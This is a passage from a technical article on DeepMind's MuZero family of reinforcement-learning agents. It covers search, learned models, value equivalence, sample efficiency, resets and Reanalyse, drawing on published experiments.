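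The scores for individual games are very uneven. Time Pilot, Assault and Krull, each above 25,000%, account for more than a quarter of the mean. MuZero beat the human tester in 51 games. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, almost zero in Venture, 3% in Pitfall and 22% in Private Eye, and it did worse than random play in Solaris and Skiing. R2D2 earned around 2,000 points in both Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, so having a model did not help MuZero there. A likely reason is that rewards in these games are rare. An agent that has never found one learns to predict zero everywhere, so its predictions cannot guide the search towards rewards.

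Results also varied between training runs. Schrittwieser and colleagues repeated the training ten times on five games. In Q*bert, the average final score was 237,394 with a standard deviation of 193,266, compared with a score of 72,276 in the main comparison. In Gravitar, the average was 10,339, compared with 6,683. Individual scores, and especially narrow wins over R2D2, are therefore much less certain than the overall result.

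### How much the search contributes

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the learned model most directly in Go, by giving fully trained versions of MuZero and AlphaZero more time per move. MuZero had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds and unrolls of only five moves, but with searches of up to ten seconds it gained as much strength as AlphaZero, which used the real rules. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), DeepMind's announcement of the journal paper, reports a gain of more than 1,000 Elo points between 0.1 and 50 seconds per move, a gap at which the stronger player should score over 99%. If the model's errors had built up quickly with depth, longer searches would have stopped helping much sooner.

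On Atari, longer searches helped far less. Scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move, then levelled off, and fell a little with much longer searches. MuZero still did well with one simulation, which means playing straight from the policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model is less accurate on Atari than in Go, and that by the end of training the policy has learned most of what the search could add. But they did not compare MuZero with an agent that searches using the real Atari game, as AlphaZero does with board games, so it is unclear how much of the levelling-off comes from the model's errors and how much from games that need less lookahead.

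Search can also help by providing better training targets, even if the finished agent hardly needs it. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained separate networks on Ms. Pac-Man with different numbers of simulations, then tested all of them with 50. Networks trained with more simulations learned faster and reached higher final scores. A network trained with only six, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, still learned an effective policy. Six simulations cannot cover every action at each step, but the search tries different actions at different steps, and the network can generalise between them. There is a lower limit, since the original MuZero failed with four or fewer simulations in tests by Danihelka and colleagues. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick and colleagues (2021) studied MuZero on a wider range of tasks, including simulated robots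 and the puzzle game Sokoban, and also found planning most useful during learning.

In another experiment on Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the search and trained the network by Q-learning, the method of learning action values that DQN and R2D2 use. They kept the network size and the amount of training the same. This version matched R2D2's final score, which suggests that they had implemented Q-learning properly, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and reached a far lower final score. They conjecture that search gives a stronger learning signal because Q-learning's targets have a large systematic error and a lot of noise.

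The size of that gap may not be typical. Ms. Pac-Man is one of MuZero's best games relative to R2D2, with 243,401 points to 42,282, whereas in Bank Heist MuZero scored 1,279 to R2D2's 24,236. The experiment also changed several things at once, since the Q-learning version had no policy output, no search-based targets and no search during play.

### Large action sets: Sampled MuZero

MuZero's search keeps statistics for every possible action, which is practical for the 362 moves in Go or the 18 joystick actions on Atari. A simulated human body with 21 controls, each with only three settings, already has more than ten billion possible actions. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws a small number $K$ of actions from the policy at each position in the tree and searches only those.

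The search then has to correct its priors. Suppose the policy gives action A a probability of 0.6 and 40 other actions 0.01 each, and ten draws produce A six times and four of the others once each. If the search compared these five actions by their original probabilities, A would have 94% of the total, although the policy gives it only 60%. The four other actions have to stand in for all 40. Sampled MuZero therefore multiplies each prior by the action's share of the draws and divides it by the probability of drawing it:

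$$\hat{\pi}(a) \;\propto\; \frac{\hat{\beta}(a)}{\beta(a)}\,\pi(a)$$

Here $\beta(a)$ is the probability of drawing action $a$ and $\hat\beta(a)$ is its share of the actual draws. When the draws come from the policy itself, $\beta$ and $\pi$ cancel and the prior is the share of draws, which is 0.6 for A and 0.1 for each of the others. Hubert and colleagues proved that a search with these priors approximates the full search, with an error that shrinks as $K$ grows.

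In Go, sampling 50 of the 362 moves came close to the strength of the full search. In Ms. Pac-Man, two sampled actions were too few and three were nearly enough. Each setting had only one training run. On simulated bodies with 56 controls, Sampled MuZero beat earlier published results with less than a tenth of the experience, again in single runs. Hubert and colleagues also tested it on a benchmark of simulated control tasks with added complications such as delays, noise and missing information. They report that it clearly beat the other methods at all three difficulty levels. Their table supports this for the easy and medium levels, but at the hard level another method did better on two of the four tasks. On the humanoid task, every method scored below 2 at the hard level, while Sampled MuZero scored 289 at the easy level.

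### Chance: Stochastic MuZero

The dynamics function predicts a single next state for each action, which suits Go and the deterministic Atari simulator but not games with dice.

This problem can make the search prefer a worse action, as well as making its predictions less accurate. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 0.7 or open a door. Behind the door is either a prize or a trap, with equal probability, and the agent sees which before deciding whether to reach in. Reaching in earns +1 for the prize and −1 for the trap, and walking away earns 0. A well-trained agent reaches in only when it sees the prize, so opening the door is worth 0.5 on average, less than the sure reward. But in the stored play of that agent, "open, then reach in" always earned +1. The model learns to predict +1 for this sequence, and the search then values opening the door at up to 1.

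*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses this error, in which what the agent sees after its first action affects both its next action and its reward. MuZero still did surprisingly well in the random environments tested there. Its value for the first action alone is correct, and its learned priors reduce the problem by steering the search away from the misleading branch unless the most probable action leads there.

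An earlier attempt to fix the problem, *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021), represents the possible effects of an action by a set of discrete codes and searches over both codes and actions. The method was tested on chess with the opponent treated as part of the environment, so that the opponent's replies look random to the agent. It clearly outperformed a version of MuZero that also learned from stored games.

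Stochastic MuZero applies a similar idea to the full algorithm. It splits each step in two, as co-author Schrittwieser (2022) explains in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*. An action first leads to an afterstate, which in backgammon is the board after a player has moved but before the opponent rolls the dice. A chance outcome then leads from the afterstate to the next state. The model adds two functions to $h$, $g$ and $f$, one to compute the afterstate and one to predict its value and the probability of each chance outcome. The search picks actions with the usual formula and samples chance outcomes from the learned probabilities. In the door example, it would consider the prize and the trap separately, choose the better action in each case, and arrive at the correct value of 0.5.

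The model learns the possible outcomes during training, without a list from the programmers. An additional network encodes what happened next as one of a fixed set of codes, and the model learns to predict the probability of each code from the afterstate alone. In backgammon, the model learned a distribution over 21 outcomes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. In Go, it learned a single outcome, and the program played as well as the original MuZero.

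Stochastic MuZero also beat the Grandmaster setting of GNU Backgammon, a strong conventional program that examines several million positions per move, while using a much smaller search. In 2048, a puzzle game in which new tiles appear at random, Schrittwieser reports better results than the best earlier agents, which had relied on a simulator of the game. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) gives its average score as about 510,000 points and describes this as comparable to the scores of other learning algorithms. Even by this account, Stochastic MuZero matched them without access to the rules.

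### Uses outside games

The clearest practical use of MuZero is in video compression. Compression software chooses how much detail to discard from each frame and must keep the file within a target size. If it uses too much data on a calm opening, a fast-moving scene later will look poor. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, treated this as a game in which each move picks one of the widely used VP9 format's 256 compression settings for a frame. MuZero ran 200 simulations per frame.

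The reward was difficult to design because the agent must balance quality against size, and the right balance differs from video to video. Mandhane and colleagues first tried a penalty for exceeding the target size, but could not tune it to work well. They then had the agent compete against its own past results, using a running average of its quality and overshoot for each video and target size. If both the new attempt and the average are within the target, the agent wins by achieving better quality than the average. Otherwise it wins by overshooting less than the average. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, as in chess, and the standard rises as the agent improves.

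On 3,062 five-second clips, the files were on average 6.28% smaller than those made with the standard VP9 method at equal quality. DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reported an average saving of 4% on a portion of YouTube's live traffic. DeepMind's overview page, *AlphaZero and MuZero*, still lists YouTube compression as MuZero's practical use. It credits new versions of AlphaZero with the faster sorting and matrix-multiplication algorithms that people sometimes attribute to MuZero.

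In this application the environment is a program, which researchers can run as often as they like. The learned model saves computation, since looking ahead with the real software would mean compressing the same frames many times. This benefit is different from being able to learn with little experience or in a setting whose rules nobody can write down.

Strang, Alès and colleagues (2025), in *Planning in Branch-and-Bound*, used MuZero in a similar way for integer programming, a class of optimisation problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Standard solvers repeatedly split such a problem into smaller ones, for instance one in which a quantity is at most 3 and another in which it is at least 4, until they have found a solution and proved that it is the best. Choosing the right quantity to split on can greatly reduce the number of subproblems. Each split in the solver requires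 solving two more optimisation problems, so using it to look ahead takes a lot of computation.

Strang and colleagues' agent learns a model that predicts hidden states for the two subproblems created by a split and whether each will need more splitting. The agent chooses splits with the Gumbel search and receives a reward of −1 for every split, so the highest total reward corresponds to the shortest proof. It outperformed earlier reinforcement-learning methods on four standard sets of problems.

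## What MuZero's model represents

MuZero's network is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies, so training never compares its hidden states with the real game. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent "can invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning." It takes both mathematics and experiments to determine how far the invented rules can differ from the real ones before the search chooses poor moves.

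### Value equivalence

Suppose a function $v$ assigns a number to every state of a game, and the agent follows a policy $\pi$. A Bellman update replaces the number for state $s$ with the average reward of the next step plus the discounted number of the state $s'$ that follows:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

Repeating the update turns any starting function into the true values of $\pi$, which is why so many planning methods rely on it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose some policies $\Pi$ and some functions $\mathcal{V}$, and call a model value equivalent to the game for that choice if

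$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

The tilde marks an update computed with the model's rewards and next states. A model can therefore be value equivalent for one choice of $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$ and not for another. Larger sets rule out more models, and if they contain every policy and every function, only a perfect model of the game remains. Small sets constrain the model very little. For example, a game with 100 states and 4 actions has 39,600 independent transition probabilities. By Grimm and colleagues' bound, requiring value equivalence for ten functions and four policies that together cover every action can leave up to 36,000 of those probabilities unconstrained.

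Models are usually trained to make the observed next states as probable as possible, as SimPLe did with screens, regardless of how the planner will use the predictions. Grimm and colleagues proved that this training can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network can represent one. In their experiments on small problems, such as moving between four rooms and catching a falling object, models trained for value equivalence on data from random play led to better policies than models trained the usual way, especially when the models had little capacity.

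Someone still has to choose the functions, and choosing all of them forces the model to describe the whole game. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, avoid the choice by comparing only the values that policies have in the model and in the game:

$$\tilde{v}_\pi(s) = v_\pi(s) \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all states } s$$

This is the condition that remains if the Bellman update runs forever, because the starting function then no longer affects the result. Many different models can satisfy it even when $\Pi$ contains every policy, and planning in any of them gives a policy that is optimal in the real game. Grimm and colleagues proved that this guarantee of optimality holds even if $\Pi$ contains only the deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state.

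### Clouds and a key

In a hypothetical game, a player stands in a courtyard with an apple, a key and a locked door. Eating the apple earns 1 point and ends the game. Picking up the key earns nothing. Opening the door requires the key, earns 10 points and ends the game. Clouds drift across the sky through 20 positions. The discount factor is 0.9.

One model predicts everything correctly except the clouds, which it ignores, so they never move in its predictions. Another ignores the key, so in its predictions picking up the key changes nothing and the door never opens.

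| Policy | Real value | Model that ignores the clouds | Model that ignores the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the apple | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Choose randomly between apple and door until the game ends | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Pick up the key, then open the door | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The model that ignores the clouds gives every policy its correct value, so it is proper value equivalent and planning with it loses no performance. It would fail the 2020 condition if $\mathcal{V}$ included a function equal to 1 when a cloud is over the door and 0 otherwise. With a cloud about to reach the door, the update for picking up the key is 0.9 in the real game and 0 in the model. This error does no harm because no policy's value depends on where the clouds are.

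The model that ignores the key is correct for every policy that never opens the door. If the agent has never opened the door, that includes every policy that produced its training data. A search with this model would choose the apple no matter how many simulations it ran, and would earn 1 instead of 9. Picking up the key by chance would not correct the model, because an agent that then ate the apple would earn what the model predicted. Only an episode in which the agent picks up the key and then opens the door produces an error to learn from. A model that reconstructed the screen would use some of its capacity to represent the clouds, but it would learn from the first pick-up that the key disappears from the ground. It still couldn't predict the 10 points before the agent had earned them.

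Grimm and colleagues use the same argument to show why their guarantee requires $\Pi$ to contain every deterministic policy. If the one policy missing from $\Pi$ is the only optimal one, the model can assign it any value. The courtyard has 40 situations (20 cloud positions, with and without the key) and three actions, so there are $3^{40}$, or about 12 billion billion, deterministic policies. No agent can try more than a tiny fraction of them.

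In 2020 Grimm and colleagues suggested that MuZero might perform so well because its training covers many policies and functions. A year later they proved a weaker claim, that reducing a simplified version of MuZero's loss also reduces the error in proper value equivalence, but only for the policy the agent is following. They then also trained MuZero's model on stored past policies and their value estimates, which gave a small but significant gain in the median score over 57 Atari games. This would not help in the courtyard example, where no past policy had opened the door.

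### Accuracy away from the agent's own play

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured these errors in trained agents. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) for 100,000 steps, 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) for a million steps, and 20 on Breakout for 500,000 steps. They saved the networks during training to test models from different stages. All three games were deterministic, as MuZero's design assumes.

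The error was measured for a fixed sequence of actions, starting from a state the agent reached in its own play. It is the difference between the total discounted reward the real game gives for that sequence and the total the model predicts. If the real rewards are 0, 0 and 1 and the model predicts 0, 0 and 0.6, the error is about 0.4. For a policy, the measure averages over the action sequences the policy would produce. It leaves out the value network, so it tests only the learned dynamics and rewards.

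For the agent's own behaviour, the error was close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily up to the unroll length used in training (ten steps for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five for Breakout). The models were therefore not exactly value equivalent even for the policy that collected their data.

He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. Cart Pole has two actions and Lunar Lander has four, so both have 256 possible sequences from each situation. The model's error was larger on sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This held in all three games and seemed to become clearer with training, possibly because the agent's behaviour became less varied.

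Most of those sequences are bad play, so accurate predictions about them are of little use in planning. It matters more whether a model can be used to identify a better policy than the agent's current one. He et al. used the model from each stage of training to evaluate the policies from all the other stages. Each model was most accurate on the policy from its own stage, and in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander early models were very inaccurate on later policies. The courtyard's key is an extreme example of this problem. The effect was weaker in Breakout, but five steps of Breakout last a third of a second, which may be too short for two policies to earn different rewards.

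To find out how much this limits planning, they ran the search with the learned model and with the real game. They tested each with both the policy network's priors and equal priors for all actions, and replaced the value network with random play inside the model. With equal priors, the learned model gave some useful guidance in Cart Pole, though much less than the real game did, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy network's priors, search in the learned model improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than search in the real game, and it could not beat the policy network in Breakout.

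The priors help because they favor the actions the model has the most data on. The policy network learns to imitate the search policy that chose the agent's moves, and those moves are also the model's training data. The search therefore spends few visits on actions that are rare in that data. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found that the model's errors were smaller on the sequences the search tried with the learned priors than with equal priors. But the search also rarely examines plans very different from what the agent already does, even if they are better.

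The planning test was harder than normal play because random play inside the model ran for up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander, over ten times the unroll length in training. MuZero normally stops at a leaf and uses the value network. In normal play, the same agents did much better with search than by sampling from the policy network, but He and colleagues could not say how much of that gain came from the model and how much from the value network. They speculate that the model mainly helps by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies. They also caution that the results may not apply to agents trained with additional losses. EfficientZero is one such agent, since it trains its predicted hidden states to match those computed from real screens.

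### What planning contributes

If the model is accurate only near the agent's current policy, search should be most useful for improving that policy in small steps during training. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by removing search from different parts of MuZero on eight tasks: Ms. Pac-Man, the Atari game Hero, a simplified Pac-Man with randomly generated mazes, Sokoban, 9×9 Go, and control of three simulated bodies. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the complete MuZero.

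| Version | Search for training targets | Search for choosing actions in training | Search in final play | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One action ahead | No | No | 46.7% |
| Learn | Full | No | No | 68.5% |
| Data | One action ahead | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Full | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Complete MuZero | Full | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Search during training accounts for most of the gain, both by producing better targets and by leading the agent into more useful situations. The better targets mattered more in Cheetah (a simulated running body), Sokoban and Go, while the more useful situations mattered more in the other tasks. Search in final play mattered a lot only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up and balance a double pendulum. Training with search trees only two actions deep gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go.

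Hamrick and colleagues also tested a trained agent that searches with the real game instead of the learned model, a comparison missing from the original MuZero paper. With 25 to 625 simulations, the median gain across tasks was only about two percentage points. Ms. Pac-Man was an exception, with a score that more than doubled at 625 simulations. But the real game contains information that is not on the screen, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible, so a player who sees only the screen could not get all of that gain. Model errors therefore seem to explain only part of why longer searches help so little outside board games.

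Better predictions of what happens next also do not help if the values at the end of the search are wrong. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action and ignores the priors, performance collapsed, even with the real game as the model. In Sokoban, a search with five simulations tries each of the five moves once and picks the one with the highest value, and this did far worse than following the policy network. The value network was the only learned part still in use, so its estimates must have been poor for moves the agent seldom makes. The priors therefore protect the search from errors in the value network as well as in the model.

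Search did not help much with unfamiliar situations either. Agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 Pac-Man mazes gained slightly from up to 125 simulations when tested on new mazes, but did much worse with more. Searching with the real game worked better, but the scores levelled off far below those of agents trained on the full range of mazes.

### Looking inside the hidden states

In five of the tasks, Hamrick and colleagues added a loss that made MuZero reconstruct its observations. Final scores hardly changed, which supports the idea that a model does not need to reproduce the screen. But MuZero began improving sooner in every task except the simulated humanoid, so reconstruction can help before the agent has found many rewards.

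de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, looked at the hidden states directly. They trained MuZero on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to reach the top of a hill. Its true state is just a position and a speed, and they gave the network a hidden state of four numbers, which they could plot. The hidden states reproduced much of the map of positions and speeds, although training had never included it as a target. The map was stretched so that states with similar values were close together. Two states can look almost the same in position and speed but be many moves apart, and the network had separated them.

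They then compared two ways to compute the hidden states along a successful run. In one, the representation function $h$ processed the real state at every step, while in the other it processed only the first state and the dynamics function $g$ predicted the rest. The two sets of hidden states ended up in completely different regions of the latent space. This is not necessarily an error, since MuZero's loss does not require them to match, and different hidden states can lead to the same predicted values and rewards. But what the network learns about one region may not carry over to the other, so the network may use its data less efficiently.

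de Vries and colleagues tested two additional losses to correct this. One pulled the predicted hidden states towards those computed from real observations, and the other reconstructed the observations. Neither helped on Cart Pole, where rewards come at every step. Both sped up learning on MountainCar, where the only success signal comes at the top of the hill, and the loss that aligned the hidden states helped more. All versions reached the same final performance.

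They also let trained agents see the real state only once every several steps and rely on the model in between. Every version still solved MountainCar with ten steps between observations, although training had unrolled the model for only three. One version with aligned hidden states solved it even with 200 steps, the full length of an episode. This test used only one run per agent.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, studied larger games: 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. They trained MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture. Adding the decoder did not consistently help or hurt the agents' play. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were mostly correct for the first few unrolled steps but were blurred after 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects were blurred or missing much earlier.

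In Breakout, the decoder could not show the ball even without unrolling. Yet the agent averaged 359 points, which is hardly possible without tracking the ball. The hidden state probably contained the ball's position in a form the decoder could not recover, so an object missing from a decoded picture may still be represented in the model. The decoder's loss also trained MuZero's own network, so decoded pictures may show details that the original MuZero's hidden states do not contain.

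Guei and colleagues then asked why search works if the model gets worse with depth. In Go, the error of a single predicted value grew with the number of unrolled steps, but the error of an average over 15 or 30 successive predictions was much smaller because some predictions were too high and others too low. This fits Silver and colleagues' explanation of why averaging in tree search suits neural networks. In Pong, averaging made no difference, which suggests that the errors all went in the same direction. However, the errors stayed within a limited range.

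Averaging can compensate only to a limited extent. With more simulations, the agents played better in Go and Gomoku and equally well in Pong, where they already had the best possible score. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, performance fell once searches reached thousands of simulations. These agents had trained with only 16 or 18 simulations per move, so a larger MuZero may start to play worse at a different number of simulations.

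### Does MuZero learn the rules?

The strongest evidence that MuZero's model learns the rules comes from board games. Guei and colleagues unrolled the model through whole games of Go and Gomoku, giving it only the opening position and the moves. The decoded boards followed the real games closely, and the researchers concluded that the network "effectively learns the game rules." In Gomoku, the model's values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. In one search tree, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the model still predicted a win for Black. In long Go searches run by Schrittwieser and colleagues, the learned model performed as well as the real rules, which would be very unlikely if it often got captures wrong.

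The rules of a game apply to every position and every move, including moves no sensible player makes. When MuZero's search in Gomoku placed a stone on an occupied point, the board decoded from its hidden state became blurred. Boards from early in training, when the agent played very differently, also decoded less accurately than recent ones. MuZero can learn to avoid illegal moves simply because they never occur in its training games, without representing why they are illegal.

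Even perfect training would not guarantee that the model learns the real rules. Grimm and colleagues describe a model of the four-rooms problem in which the player often moves diagonally, which the real game forbids. The model still has the correct value for every policy because the errors cancel out. It would be as good for planning as the true model, but anyone who inferred the rules from it would get them wrong.

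"Learns the rules" is therefore a reasonable shorthand for Go and Gomoku, as long as the positions resemble those in MuZero's own games. It is an overstatement for Atari, where the decoded observations drifted away from the real ones when the model ran for much longer than the five steps used in training. More accurately, MuZero learns to predict the results of play similar to its own. Millions of varied self-play games cover a wide range of play in board games, but two hours of an Atari game cover a much narrower range, and many of the actions a search could consider lie outside it.

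## Sample efficiency and the reuse of past experience

An agent with only two hours of play has to learn more from each step. Most ways of doing that use extra computation, and training repeatedly on the same steps causes other problems.

### Data, computation, time and final score

Sample efficiency measures only how much experience an agent needs to reach a given score, while compute efficiency measures how much calculation it needs. Elapsed training time depends on both the amount of calculation and how much of it runs in parallel. Final performance is the level at which the agent stops improving, regardless of how much experience or calculation it used.

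An agent can lead on some of these measures and trail on others. Craftax-Classic is a two-dimensional survival game, a version of the older benchmark Crafter that Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote to run up to 250 times faster. They trained an agent with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a model-free method that trains on its latest play and then discards it, and the agent averaged 90% of the optimal reward after a billion steps. In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used a learned model to train an agent that earned 69.66% of the maximum reward after a million steps. The model-based agent was far more sample-efficient, but the PPO agent ended up playing better. The PPO run also took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, so anyone with a fast simulator who only wants a strong player has little reason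 to save steps.

An agent that uses more data can still train in less time. In Schrittwieser and colleagues' comparison for the original MuZero, Rainbow trained on 200 million Atari frames in ten days, and R2D2 trained on 37.5 billion in five. R2D2 used nearly 190 times as many frames but finished in half the time because it ran many copies of the game at once.

### Replacing experience with computation

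The simplest way to learn more from the same play is to train on it more often. The replay ratio is the number of learning updates per environment step. DQN had a ratio of 0.25 and used 32 stored steps per update, so it trained on each step about eight times. With a ratio of 2 and updates of the same size, an agent trains on each step 64 times on average, which takes more computation but no more play.

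Data augmentation adds variety to stored play. The agent DrQ shifts each stored screen by a few pixels at random before training on it. This small shift does not change the correct value of the situation, so the network has to produce similar values for many versions of the same screen and cannot memorise just one of them.

Rewards are rare in many games, so most steps contain little information about values. Auxiliary predictions give the network more to learn from each step. SPR (self-predictive representations), for example, also trains its network to predict its own hidden states several steps ahead, given the actions the agent took, so the network can learn even from steps where the score does not change. SPR makes these predictions by unrolling a small model, much as MuZero does, but it never searches with the model and instead chooses actions by their action values, like DQN.

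These techniques produced the early gains on Atari 100k. SimPLe, which practised on simulated screens, had a median human-normalised score of 0.144 in 2019. Data-efficient Rainbow achieved a similar result that year without a model, using the older agent Rainbow with new settings, mainly more updates per environment step. SPR, built on Rainbow, reached a published median of 0.415 in 2020. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) report medians from more runs: 0.191 for data-efficient Rainbow, 0.304 for DrQ and 0.433 for SPR. Even the best of these agents scored less than half as much as the human tester on the median game.

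### Overfitting to early play

A network that trains many times on a few steps can fit them so closely that it learns little from later ones. A replay buffer increases this risk for the earliest steps, because they stay in it longest. Suppose an agent draws 64 stored steps at random for every new one, from everything it has played so far, until it has played 100,000 steps. The expected number of times it trains on step $i$ is

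$$64 \sum_{t=i}^{100{,}000} \frac{1}{t} \;\approx\; 64 \ln\frac{100{,}000}{i}$$

which is 295 times for step 1,000, 44 times for step 50,000, and less than once for step 99,000. The steps it trains on most therefore come from the time when it played worst.

Nikishin and colleagues call the resulting problem the primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. They demonstrated an extreme form of it with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a model-free method for controlling simulated bodies, on a task in which a four-legged robot learns to run. After the first 100 steps, they stopped collecting experience and updated the networks 100,000 times on those steps alone, then resumed normal training. Almost a million steps later, the agent had still not recovered. This setup is unrealistic, but as few as nine updates per step were enough to make SAC perform poorly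 on the same task.

An agent that plays badly also collects bad data, so either the data or the network could have caused the failure. To find out which, Nikishin and colleagues gave an untrained agent the failed agent's replay buffer. Its score rose quickly to near the best possible, which showed that the buffer held enough information and that the failed network could no longer learn from it.

"The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning" counters the bias by resetting part of the network to random values at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. In SPR, the last of five layers is reset every 20,000 steps. The score drops after each reset, then recovers quickly because the agent can relearn from all its stored experience. Emptying the buffer as well greatly reduced performance. On Atari 100k, with 20 runs per game, resets raised SPR's interquartile mean from 0.380 to 0.478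 and its mean from 0.578 to 0.911.

The benefit of resets depends on how much the agent trains on its data. At four updates per step, resets improved SPR by more than 40%. For SAC at 32 updates per step, they more than doubled the score. At SPR's usual two updates per step, they made no difference with three-step value targets but improved performance by up to 40% with noisier 20-step targets. Resets thus allow replay ratios that would otherwise ruin an agent's performance, and later sample-efficient agents such as BBF, from *Bigger, Better, Faster*, rely on them.

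Researchers are less certain why resets work. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they have moved from early overfitting as the explanation towards causes they can measure in the network. These include dead neurons (units that output zero for every input and so stop learning), parameters that keep growing, and hidden layers that represent fewer and fewer independent features. A reset replaces the affected layers in all these cases, so its success does not show which cause matters most.

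### Reanalyse: new targets for old play

Resets do not fix stale targets. MuZero's policy target for a stored step comes from the search it ran when it played that step. If the network has improved since then, a new search with the current network would give a better target.

Outdated policy targets hardly mattered when MuZero trained on 20 billion frames per game. Its buffer held the latest 25 million environment steps, which at four frames per step is 0.5% of the run, and training used only about one state in ten. With 200 million frames, the same buffer would hold half of the run, and training on it repeatedly would pull the policy back towards the moves a much weaker agent preferred.

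Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore added Reanalyse, which builds each training example as follows:

1. Draw a moment $t$ from the buffer, along with the observations, actions and rewards that followed it.
2. Run the newest representation function on the stored observations at $t$, and search from the resulting hidden state with the newest network. Do the same for each of the next five steps. The agent plays no actions, because the search takes place entirely inside the model.
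3. Use the new visit counts as the policy targets.
4. Build each value target from the next five recorded rewards and an estimate of the value after them. The estimate comes from a target network, a recent copy of the main network that changes only at intervals, which keeps the targets stable.
5. Keep the recorded rewards as reward targets, then unroll the model and update the network as usual.

Replay trains repeatedly on the same target, whereas Reanalyse computes a new target each time. This takes considerable computation. Preparing one example requires six searches of 50 simulations each, or 300 calls to the dynamics function, while training on it requires only five. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this refreshing of old targets as one of the main reasons MuZero-style agents are data-efficient.

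Suppose that early in training on Breakout, the search gave "left" 30 visits and "right" 20, and the agent moved left and missed the ball. Reanalyse later searches again from the same screen and gives "left" 4 visits and "right" 46. The policy target for "right" rises from 0.4 to 0.92, even though the agent never moved right at that moment. The value target still contains the rewards that followed the miss, so Reanalyse removes staleness completely from the policy target but only partly from the value target.

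Leaving out the recorded rewards would solve this, since the search also gives a value for the stored situation. Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, compared training with and without them at 20 million frames per game, when nearly all targets came from old play. The median was 127% with five recorded rewards and 115% with none. They suspect that relying on the network's own estimates too early introduces a larger error than outdated rewards do. EfficientZero, which has far less data, keeps the recorded rewards but uses fewer of them for older play.

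The first version of MuZero Reanalyse used fresh policy targets for 80% of its updates. Schrittwieser and colleagues also reduced the weight of the value error to a quarter to limit overfitting. The first two rows of the table come from the original MuZero paper, and the others come from the 2021 paper, which used an improved network. All scores are human-normalised and cover 57 games.

| Version | Frames per game | Median | Mean |
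|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| MuZero Reanalyse | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |
| Improved network | 2 billion | 1,332% | 4,094% |
| Improved network | 200 million | 1,006% | 2,856% |
| Improved network | 20 million | 127% | 451% |

MuZero Reanalyse reached more than a third of MuZero's median score with a hundredth of the play. Both trained for 12 hours and a million updates. The best earlier model-free agent in the 200-million-frame comparison, LASER, had a median of 431%. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not report a median for the original MuZero at 200 million frames, so these figures do not show how much of MuZero Reanalyse's lead over LASER comes from Reanalyse.

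A rerun of the older network with sticky actions had a median score of 693% at 200 million frames. Newer residual blocks, layer normalisation (which keeps the signals inside the network at a steady scale) and a different optimiser raised the median to 1,006% with the same number of frames. Gains in sample efficiency can therefore come from ordinary network engineering as well as from better use of data.

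The runs in the last three rows used the same number of updates and searches, so only the balance between new and old play changed. Cutting the data from 2 billion to 200 million frames lowered the median score by about a quarter, but the next tenfold cut, to 20 million, lowered it by seven eighths. Atari 100k allows only 400,000 frames, a fiftieth of that. More searching over old play can make up for a large reduction in data, but it falls far short when data is this scarce.

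### Learning from stored play alone

In offline reinforcement learning, all the targets come from stored play, so the agent can train without playing any new games. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this with MuZero Unplugged, a version of MuZero trained entirely by Reanalyse. Most offline methods add penalties or corrections to stop the agent from overrating actions that its data does not cover. MuZero Unplugged adds none and uses the same settings as ordinary MuZero.

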